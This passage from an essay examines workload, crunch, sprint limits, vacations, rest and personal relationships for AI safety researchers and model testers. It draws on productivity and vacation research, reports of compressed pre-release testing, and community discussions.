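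The survey can't rule this out, but it is still a reason not to treat long hours as a sign of a strong team, because teams often crunch to make up for a bad plan. The comparison with AI safety is closest for engineers building a shared tool or testing a model for a fixed release date, and weaker for someone working alone on a new idea.

Some studios limited overtime instead of banning it. Blue Fang Games usually scheduled one crunch week of about 48 hours for each early or middle milestone and two such weeks for each of the last ones. Its head, Howie, thought workers could absorb 15–20% more work for short periods. *Combatting Crunch from the Margins* (2021) reports that Blue Fang and another studio, Relentless Software, also built up to 15–25% spare time into their schedules for emergencies. Both said they delivered games on time and within budget.

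Two studios' accounts of their own success are weak evidence, but a 48-hour week is sensible. Among munitions workers in the First World War, output rose in proportion to hours up to about 49 a week. If the same were true of game developers, a 48-hour week would produce nearly 20% more output than a 40-hour week, without the steep losses of a 60- or 70-hour week.

### Testing models before release

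Safety testers work to some of the tightest external deadlines in the field. A company usually sets its own release date and can move it, but the testers can't. In June 2026, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, so testers may get less than 30 days.

Longer hours add only a little to what testers can do in such a window. If their output followed the munitions workers' curve, testers who went from 40 hours a week to 60 would fit 38 to 41 days of normal work into 30. A team of three could gain about as much by borrowing a fourth tester who already knew the tests. Longer hours also can't speed up some tests, such as one in which an AI agent has to run for a week before a fault appears.

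In July 2024, the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had compressed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet a May launch date. The company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. A member of the testing team said a week was enough to complete the tests, but conceded it was not the best way to do them. OpenAI denied cutting corners.

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that some testers of OpenAI's newer models had only days, whereas testers of GPT-4 had had six months. One person who tested GPT-4 said some dangerous abilities came to light only after two months, so a 30-day test would have missed them. To find out how much harm a model could do in the wrong hands, testers can give it extra training on a dangerous subject such as biology. The newspaper said OpenAI had done this with an older model but had not reported results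 for its newest ones. The company said automation had made its tests more efficient.

Neither case shows that tired testers missed something they would have caught when rested. The main loss was the tests that nobody had time to run, and longer hours could have made room for only some of them. A team with too little time should therefore state in its report which tests it skipped, so that readers don't take a missing result as reassurance.

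The windows also recur. If three companies each released a major model every four months, and their 30-day windows never overlapped, a team that tested every model would spend 270 days a year inside a window. Sprinting before every release would mean chronic overwork, which may help explain the stress reported among staff at Britain's AI Security Institute. Such a team needs enough people to cover a typical window at normal hours, and can reserve sprints for the rare model that shows something alarming.

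### Cycles of overwork and collapse

The therapists Rodriguez spoke to described how, without a fixed end point, some of their clients can give work everything they have, neglect their own needs and eventually crash, then start again. Rodriguez said this becomes more common the longer people work on problems such as AI risk. One survey respondent described swinging from frantic, anxious effort to being "deeply burnt out and procrastinating".

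Greenberg considers this a bad strategy even for someone who cares only about results. He pointed out that Olympic athletes don't train at their limit every day, because rest and variety help them improve. He said fear prepares the body for drastic action but is unhealthy as a permanent state. He suggested that people imagine a dial for their fear and ask where they would set it. Rodriguez had felt that intense fear was proportionate to the danger, but when she considered the question, she decided she would set hers much lower, though not at zero.

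He also thought some people overwork for status. In a community that admires effort, they may compete over who can push themselves hardest, even beyond what anyone else admires. Rodriguez recognised some of this in herself. She wanted to believe she worked hard purely to do good, but she also wanted her manager and others to admire her for it.

External deadlines seem to suit some people. The participant in an online discussion whose hours rose and fell with users' demands and upcoming events didn't think the long weeks did them much damage. Another participant could work only in short, unpredictable bursts, when they did their best work, and then had to rest for a while. They were trying to find a more lasting solution.

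A third participant suggested that people burn out when their work stops feeling rewarding, not simply because they work a lot, but said the claim needed a source. It fits the evidence that low reward contributes to burnout. It could also explain why event organisers cope better than the therapists' clients, since an organiser sees the guests enjoy themselves, while someone driven by a general sense of emergency may never see a result. But these are a few people's impressions of themselves. The therapists mainly see people who are struggling, and someone who feels fine after years of 70-hour weeks may still burn out later.

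### How to limit a sprint

A short sprint mainly gets work done earlier. A tester who works 60 hours a week for four weeks gains 1.1 to 1.5 weeks of normal output, by the munitions workers' curve. If the tester then takes a week off, the net gain is at most about half a week. But the extra work gets done while its results can still delay a release, which may matter far more than the total output. Researchers have much less reason to rush for a deadline they could move.

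A limited sprint, unlike chronic overwork, has a fixed end date, a defined product, scheduled recovery and a rule for stopping early. The end date matters because sprints tend to grow. One team in the diary study had a contract that vastly underestimated the work. As the deadline approached, its leader lengthened the core hours to 8 a.m.–7 p.m. and told people not to make plans for the next three weekends. One member called it a "death march". None of the experiments above compared sprints with and without an end date, so the case for having one rests mostly on experience and common sense. Spare time in the schedule, as at the studios in *Combatting Crunch from the Margins*, makes the date easier to keep.

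The evidence for a defined product is somewhat better. In the diaries, people under pressure did more creative thinking when they could concentrate on one activity, and a clear product helps a team decide which other tasks to drop. A clear product is something like a write-up of 12 specified tests, not a general aim like making the model safer. The team in the diary study had a clear product and still got into trouble, so someone also has to check that the work can be done in the time available.

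Scheduled recovery has the most support of the four. The effect of a high-pressure day on creative thinking lasted at least two more days, and munitions workers without a day off produced about 10% less in the same weekly hours. Neither result shows how much rest someone needs after a month of long weeks. It makes sense to schedule the time off before the sprint begins, because another urgent task will probably be waiting at the end.

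No direct evidence supports the stopping rule, but the diary study gives a good reason to have one. If people feel most creative on the days when they are least creative, they shouldn't rely on how the sprint feels. A team could agree in advance to stop if anyone sleeps badly for a week, or if reviewers start finding twice as many mistakes as usual. Someone outside the sprint should decide whether to stop. Most people in the proofreading experiment were happy to set binding deadlines for themselves, but no group submitted much more than half of its documents.

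## Vacations, rest days and life outside work

Researchers who never sprint still have to decide how much of the year to take off. Commenters on *Consider chilling out in 2028* argued about this in 2025, and in the end they differed by only about two weeks a year.

The argument began with the person who worked 50 to 70 hours a week regardless of their timelines. They took as little vacation as they could psychologically manage, usually two to four weeks a year, because they wanted to build at least a decade's worth of things.

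An advocate of vacation replied that "take all your vacation" was better advice for almost any goal, because people need rest and readers of that forum tend to take too little. A sceptic asked for evidence, guessing that more work produces more output, at least for someone who feels good while doing it. To increase output, rest has to improve people's work enough to make up for the work they missed. The sceptic thought 70 hours a week with two to four weeks off a year was a reasonable default for anyone who felt good on it. If sleep and getting ready for it take nine hours a day, that schedule fills two-thirds of waking hours in about 95% of weeks.

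The advocate then accepted four weeks off and objected only to two. Judging by the long-term health of people the advocate knew, two weeks seemed too little for someone working 70 hours a week. The sceptic also gave some ground, and was willing to bet, though not at extreme odds, that a culture that emphasises working more than 60 hours a week harms an organisation's productivity unless the organisation takes special care to hire people suited to those hours.

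### What two more weeks cost

Someone who takes four weeks off a year instead of two works 48 weeks instead of 50, which is 4% less. To produce as much, they have to get about 4.2% more done per hour. The advocate thought that being refreshed and seeing the work from a new angle would easily achieve this.

For people who work very long hours, shortening the week may reduce output less than taking a vacation. At 70 hours a week, a two-week vacation removes 140 hours of work and 4% of the year's output. Spread over 50 weeks, the same 140 hours would shorten each week by 2.8 hours, to about 67. The munitions workers' output peaked at around 63 hours a week, so someone on the same curve could make that cut without losing any output. For someone who works 45 hours a week, a shorter week and a longer vacation would reduce output by about the same amount.

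For people who work very long weeks, extra vacation is therefore better than free evenings only if a long break benefits them in a way that a free evening can't.

### How long the benefit lasts

People feel better on vacation. *Efficacy of a smartphone-based intervention — “Holidaily” — promoting recovery behaviour in workers* is the plan for a trial of an app meant to help workers keep up restful habits after they return. It describes a study that followed workers into their time off. Their fatigue, mood, tension, energy and satisfaction improved by 0.73 standard deviations from before the vacation to the middle of it, enough to move an average person to about the 77th percentile.

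Studies disagree about how quickly the benefits of a vacation fade after people return to work. De Bloom, Kompier and colleagues (2009), in *Do We Recover from Vacation?*, found only seven studies good enough to pool. Health and well-being improved by 0.43 standard deviations, then fell by 0.38 after people went back to work. De Bloom later wrote in the British Psychological Society's *Making holidays work* that the improvements had vanished within two to four weeks. In *Effects of vacation from work on health and well-being*, de Bloom, Geurts and colleagues followed 96 people on winter sports vacations and found that most of the benefit was gone within a week of their return.

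A later meta-analysis, *We Continue to Recover Through Vacation!*, covered 13 studies of 1,428 people whose vacations lasted 11 days on average. It found an improvement of 0.25 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 60th percentile. The benefit had disappeared by the second week back at work, according to *Effectiveness of the mobile application Holidaily in reducing work-related rumination*.

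In *I Need a Vacation*, Grant, Buchanan and Shockley (2025) pooled 32 studies from nine countries and concluded that vacations help more, and for longer, than earlier reviews had suggested. The benefit to well-being lasted 43 days on average, according to UNC Charlotte's summary, *Ryan Grant explains how vacation time impacts employee well-being* (2026). The summary also reports that performance improved over that period, but the meta-analysis was about well-being.

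Some of the disagreement may come from when researchers take their first measurement. People often rush to finish work in the week before they leave, so measuring then can make the vacation look more helpful than it was. Others are already cheerful because they are looking forward to the trip, which can make it look less helpful. Measuring two weeks before the vacation avoids much of this. The Psychologist, a British magazine, suggested that a heavy workload on return could quickly undo a vacation's benefits, and that easing back in over a few days might preserve them.

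The benefits of a short break may last for weeks. In *Short Vacation Improves Stress-Level and Well-Being in German-Speaking Middle-Managers*, 40 managers took four nights off, half of them at a hotel and half at home. They still reported less stress after 30 days and better well-being after 45. The researchers thought four nights might be long enough to recover and short enough to avoid a large backlog. But everyone in the trial had time off, so it can't show how the managers would have felt if they had stayed at work.

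These estimates allow a stricter test of the advocate's arithmetic. A 4.2% rise in output per hour makes up for the work lost in two weeks off only if it lasts all year. If the benefit fades, output per hour has to rise much more while the benefit lasts. The table assumes the benefit stays constant and then stops.

| How the person takes two extra weeks | Benefit lasts two weeks | Benefit lasts 43 days |
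|---|---|---|
| One two-week vacation | Output per hour must rise by 100% | 33% |
| Two separate one-week vacations | 50% | 16% |

Even the most favourable of these figures, a 16% rise for 12 weeks of the year, would be hard to achieve. It is roughly the rise that the chief executives' data implied for moving from 40 hours a week to 60. The extra output from feeling refreshed probably doesn't make up for two weeks off, though it is more likely to if the time is split into several breaks.

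A better case for vacation is that it might prevent burnout. If burnout costs six months of work, as in the earlier model, two extra weeks off each year make up for the lost work if they lower the yearly chance of burnout by about 8 percentage points, for example from 20% to 12%. If the months saved have only an even chance of coming before AGI, the reduction has to be about 15 points. None of these vacation studies followed people long enough to show whether time off prevents burnout by that much.

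### Switching off, and what it does for output

Psychologists use the term "detachment" for mentally leaving work behind during time off. A researcher who spends a week at the beach wondering why an experiment failed has not detached from work. Grant and colleagues recommend disconnecting fully and being physically active on vacation.

The most useful evidence on detachment and performance is a 2017 meta-analysis by Johannes Wendsche and Andrea Lohmann-Haislah, which pooled 91 samples totaling more than 38,000 employees. Those who detached more from work slept better, were less exhausted and did somewhat better at their assigned tasks, but were slightly less creative. This doesn't prove that detaching makes people less creative, because someone with a promising idea may find it hard to stop thinking about it. Still, the link fits the common experience of solving a problem in the shower. Researchers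 who want both rest and new ideas could let their minds wander over a question that interests them while staying away from their messages.

In a 2014 study, De Bloom and colleagues tested the creative thinking of 46 workers by asking them to list unusual uses for everyday objects before and after a summer vacation of two to three weeks. After the vacation, their ideas covered a wider range of categories but were no more original. If the wider range carries over to ideas for experiments, it would be a modest gain for a researcher stuck on one approach.

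Some of this research has looked at performance, but usually through ratings or short tests. The clearest measurement of output still comes from the munitions factory, where output was 10% lower when people worked without a day off. That is better evidence for a weekly rest day than for a month's vacation.

A day off doesn't always provide rest. *Rest Days vs Recovery Days*, by someone who burned out at the Center for Applied Rationality, defines a recovery day as one when a person is too depleted to do much except sleep, watch television or play with a phone. On a rest day, they have enough energy to do something they actually want to do. Someone who spends every Saturday recovering has only Sunday left for rest. If they spend Sunday recovering too, their working week is probably too long.

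Spencer Greenberg, whose survey found that difficulty switching off was the most common complaint, told 80,000 Hours that people often choose poor forms of rest, such as opening social media and ending up reading alarming news about AI. He suggests replacing social media with something that meets the same need and that they will be glad to have done, such as walking the dog or calling a friend. Replacing it with useful work usually fails because the person still needs rest.

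In a discussion among effective altruists, one participant argued that people who can work more hours without changing their way of life are probably not depleted, and would get more done if they worked those extra hours. Another replied that going away might help for reasons that have little to do with tiredness, since people meet others and see things that change how they think about their work. A vacation might then help even someone who feels fine, although visiting the people who use their software might help more.

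### What employers offer

OpenAI gave most of its staff a week off at the start of July 2025. *Wired* reported that many employees had been working 80 hours a week and that executives planned to work through the break. Meta was recruiting OpenAI's researchers at the time, and an internal message warned staff that Meta would use the week to pressure them to decide quickly.

During a shared week off, colleagues send fewer messages and create less work to come back to than they would during individual leave. But if the vacation research is right, the benefit of the week off would have faded by mid-August at the latest. One week off after months of 80-hour weeks is better seen as a short recovery than as a sustainable schedule.

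Britain's AI Security Institute has a more conventional policy. Its job advertisements have offered at least 25 days of annual leave, eight public holidays, extra breaks for the whole team and three days for volunteering. The annual leave and public holidays total at least 33 days, compared with the 28 that British law requires for employees who work five days a week. American law requires no paid vacation, so a researcher who moves from London to San Francisco may have to negotiate for it.

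Generous leave didn't prevent the stress reported at the institute in September 2026. Staff may find it hard to take time off if one company's release follows another's, and leave doesn't lengthen the testing windows. For research fellows, one week off during a 12-week fellowship uses up 8% of the time they have to produce work that will win them their next position.

In a discussion of *Hiking an analogy for sustainable work*, a manager who ran conferences for effective altruists thought it would be sad to hold fewer events or miss a good hire because they felt they were supposed to take time off, particularly when they didn't find time off restful. But the manager was taking time off that week for a niece's first birthday. Some software teams make vacation compulsory, which also reveals which tasks only one person knows how to do. That would be useful in a small AI safety organisation,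 where a sudden illness could otherwise stop a project.

Leslie Perlow and Jessica Porter of Harvard Business School tested compulsory time off at Boston Consulting Group, whose consultants expected to always be available. In the first experiment, each member of a team had to take a full day off in the middle of every week. In the second, each had one evening a week without work or email after 6 p.m. Many consultants resisted at first, and some feared for their careers.

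After five months, consultants with guaranteed time off were more satisfied with their jobs and work-life balance than colleagues on ordinary teams, and more likely to imagine staying at the firm. Clients reported either no difference or better work. Perlow and Porter relied on people's opinions and did not measure output. The teams also met weekly to discuss how the work was going, which may have helped as much as the evening off. Even so, these teams could cover for an absent member once they had to plan for it. An evaluation team could try this by giving each tester a different evening off, even in the weeks before a release.

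### Living fast and living slowly

Two writers in the effective altruism movement disagreed in 2025 about whether short timelines should change life outside work. The first, an essayist, felt caught between a world where life went on at its usual pace and one where AI would transform everything within a few years. The essayist could bear to think in terms of the second world for minutes or hours at a time before their mind returned to normal by itself.

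The essayist called living in the slow world a form of denial but recommended it anyway. In the essayist's view, people trying to reduce the risk from AI should work in the fast world but not live there. Otherwise they may come to pity every commuter and schoolchild as someone struggling pointlessly towards a disaster.

A philosopher working on a doctorate replied that people should live as if they had ten years left. The philosopher argued that a leisurely private life avoids the issue if AGI might bring abundance or extinction within that time, and that, "setting burnout aside", time spent on one thing can always be spent on another. The philosopher cared little for weddings or evenings at the pub, preferred large questions about history and the universe, and admitted this was unusual.

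The exception for burnout is a large concession, because much of the case for rest depends on burnout. The ten-year horizon is also a poor reason to hurry, since the year-long sprint modelled earlier loses its advantage long before then.

A short horizon weakens the case for things whose benefits come late, such as saving for retirement, but not for leisure that is enjoyable right away, such as dinner with friends. One commenter similarly argued that a slow life is what makes living worthwhile and so matters more if little time remains. The philosopher was trying to become a public intellectual with wide interests and would have given very different advice to someone working directly on AI safety, who might do better to study one subject in depth.

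Another commenter objected that speed isn't the same as impact, arguing that taking in more information doesn't by itself lead to better decisions and that hard problems call for reflection and changes of course. They liked the idea of living with limited time in mind, but thought it should lead people to choose priorities and drop the rest.

The most serious warning came from a commenter who had experienced mania or its milder form, hypomania. These are episodes of abnormally high energy that occur in bipolar disorder, often with racing thoughts, grand plans and reckless decisions. The commenter noticed that the philosopher's description of fast living overlapped with these episodes. They did not diagnose anyone, and accepted that some people might live that way in good health, but they had found their own episodes at least as damaging as depression.

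An AI safety researcher may have good reasons to believe that their work affects the future of humanity, so a friend can't tell from that belief alone whether they are becoming manic. Sleep is a better guide, because a person in an ordinary sprint sleeps too little and feels tired, while a person becoming manic may sleep for three hours and feel no need for more. Losing sleep can also trigger an episode in people with bipolar disorder, so a sprint carries a risk for them that average burnout figures don't measure.

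### Love, children and hobbies

Anna Salamon wrote in *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?* that she was glad to see people pursue all their long-term goals, including love and children, and unhappy when they shelved those goals because they thought AI risk demanded it. She feared that setting aside their deepest wishes damages people's ability to care about anything. In her exchange with Buck Shlegeris, she added that people who work 60 hours a week for long periods often give up important personal goals without noticing.

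She considered this the hardest of her opinions to justify. She based it on her own experience, what she had seen in other people and her general expectations about how minds work. Many people, though not all, had also told her that they lost their serious hobbies or intellectual interests because of effective altruism or AI safety. That is some evidence of a pattern, but the cause is unclear because burnout and depression also make people lose interest in hobbies. The loss may be a symptom of a problem that began at work. Many people who delay having children for a career in medicine or law still seem to care about their patients and clients.

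A simpler argument against putting off having children doesn't depend on her claim. Suppose the researcher in the first example of a timeline, whose median for AGI was three years, is 33 and decides to wait until after AGI to have a child. There is about a one in five chance that they will still be waiting at 43. They could still return to a neglected hobby then, but many women can no longer conceive at that age.

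One reader of Salamon's essay recognised that people might welcome such a sacrifice because every move in an emergency is forced, so nobody has to face uncertainty or take full responsibility for a choice. Someone unsure about a relationship, for example, can find it easier to say "AGI is coming" than to make up their mind. The same reader often had trouble believing that the future existed, and thought they would behave differently if they believed it did.

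### Status and guilt

Some AI startups treat long hours as a selling point. *996* (Ronacher, 2025) collected examples from founders and investors, one of whom advertised a "996" schedule alongside an amazing salary and a shared house in San Francisco. Ronacher, a programmer, enjoys working late but thought such a schedule would leave no room for his family, long walks and unhurried conversations. He objected especially to founders who expect these hours from employees, whose stake in the company is much smaller.

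Enthusiastic people may not notice the pressure they are under. In Interconnects, Nathan Lambert compared OpenAI staff who love the culture there with student athletes, for whom 20 hours of training a week on top of a full course load can feel easy. Like Greenberg, he thought people should learn from athletes' attitude to rest.

Norms also vary between organisations. A few years ago, someone who lived with several effective altruists during the pandemic observed that the people they knew at Redwood Research and Open Philanthropy worked more than 45 hours a week by default, while 35 to 45 might be normal at the Centre for Effective Altruism. A newcomer to one of these organisations can easily mistake its habits for the field's standard.

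People also see their colleagues' output more often than their leisure. One participant in an online discussion had many friends who seemed very productive, and regularly saw them travelling, going to parties, reading novels and sharing jokes. Someone who knew them only through their papers might have assumed they worked all the time. A research lead who mentions a week in the mountains gives junior colleagues a more accurate picture and shows them that leave is acceptable.

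Guilt makes it harder to use permission to rest. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Luisa Rodriguez said that people in her field have to live with the thought that every hour of board games is an hour not spent reducing existential risk. Knowing that she had human limits helped her a little, but not enough to rest without guilt. The thought is misleading because what matters is how much she would have achieved in that hour, and at the end of a 55-hour week, a person may achieve very little.

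Greenberg described a distinction he had heard from Stephen Zerfas, a guest on his podcast. People who run on "dirty fuel" drive themselves with harsh self-criticism, which often works but is hard on them psychologically and may not last. Those who run on "clean fuel" rely on curiosity, enthusiasm or the company of a collaborator. Greenberg didn't expect anyone to switch at once, since people are understandably afraid to give up a method that has brought them success. He recommended trying other motives on small tasks first, to see whether the work gets done just as well.

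A productivity coach writes in *You're enough* that many ambitious effective altruists measure themselves against expectations they can't realistically meet from where they are. This is hardest for people with a new chronic illness, who keep comparing themselves with what they could do before. The coach averages less than 40 hours a week because of health problems, and has become happier and more productive by making time for enjoyment and no longer feeling guilty about needing more rest than others. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that a sustainable pace for some people is well below a standard working week.

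### Relationships outside the field

In the San Francisco Bay Area, people in AI safety can work, live and spend every weekend with others in the field. One person who spent the summer of 2026 at Constellation, an office that many of the field's organisations share, liked much of this. Colleagues who understand the work can make an unusual career less lonely. But the subject also comes up at lunch, at home and at parties, so people don't get away from work by leaving the office. A resident on the same programme burned out quickly and returned to a more conventional path. The resident already had trouble separating work from private life and the setting made that harder, so workload alone didn't seem to explain the burnout.

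*Advice to a new EA org employee* warns that work, housing, dating and friendship overlap heavily for many people in the effective altruism movement. Someone who quarrels with a housemate who is also their manager can lose their home, job and friends. The piece suggests that anyone who has had bitter break-ups or clashes with housemates should keep these parts of life more separate, and notes that a friend today may be in the same chain of management in six months.

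Relationships outside the field can suffer too. An old friend may take AI risk seriously and still find that the person working on it has become more intense and harder to talk to. A parent may believe the danger is real but think their child was crazy to drop out of university. Researchers can easily mistake these reactions for disbelief in the risk and respond with another argument about AI, which misses what the friend or parent is worried about.

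People who knew a researcher before they entered the field can notice changes that newer colleagues can't, including signs of burnout or mania. They also don't share the field's assumptions, so they can ask questions that nobody at work would think to ask.

Nobody has measured how often AI safety work strains relationships. The Constellation visitor planned to interview people in the field in autumn 2026 and, where possible, their partners, relatives, old friends and former colleagues. The visitor was unsure the problem was as large as it had seemed that summer, and was prepared to change their mind if the first ten interviews showed that most relationships were fine. Comparable interviews with the families of junior doctors or startup employees would help show whether AI safety is unusual, since long hours and a move to a new city strain relationships in any occupation.
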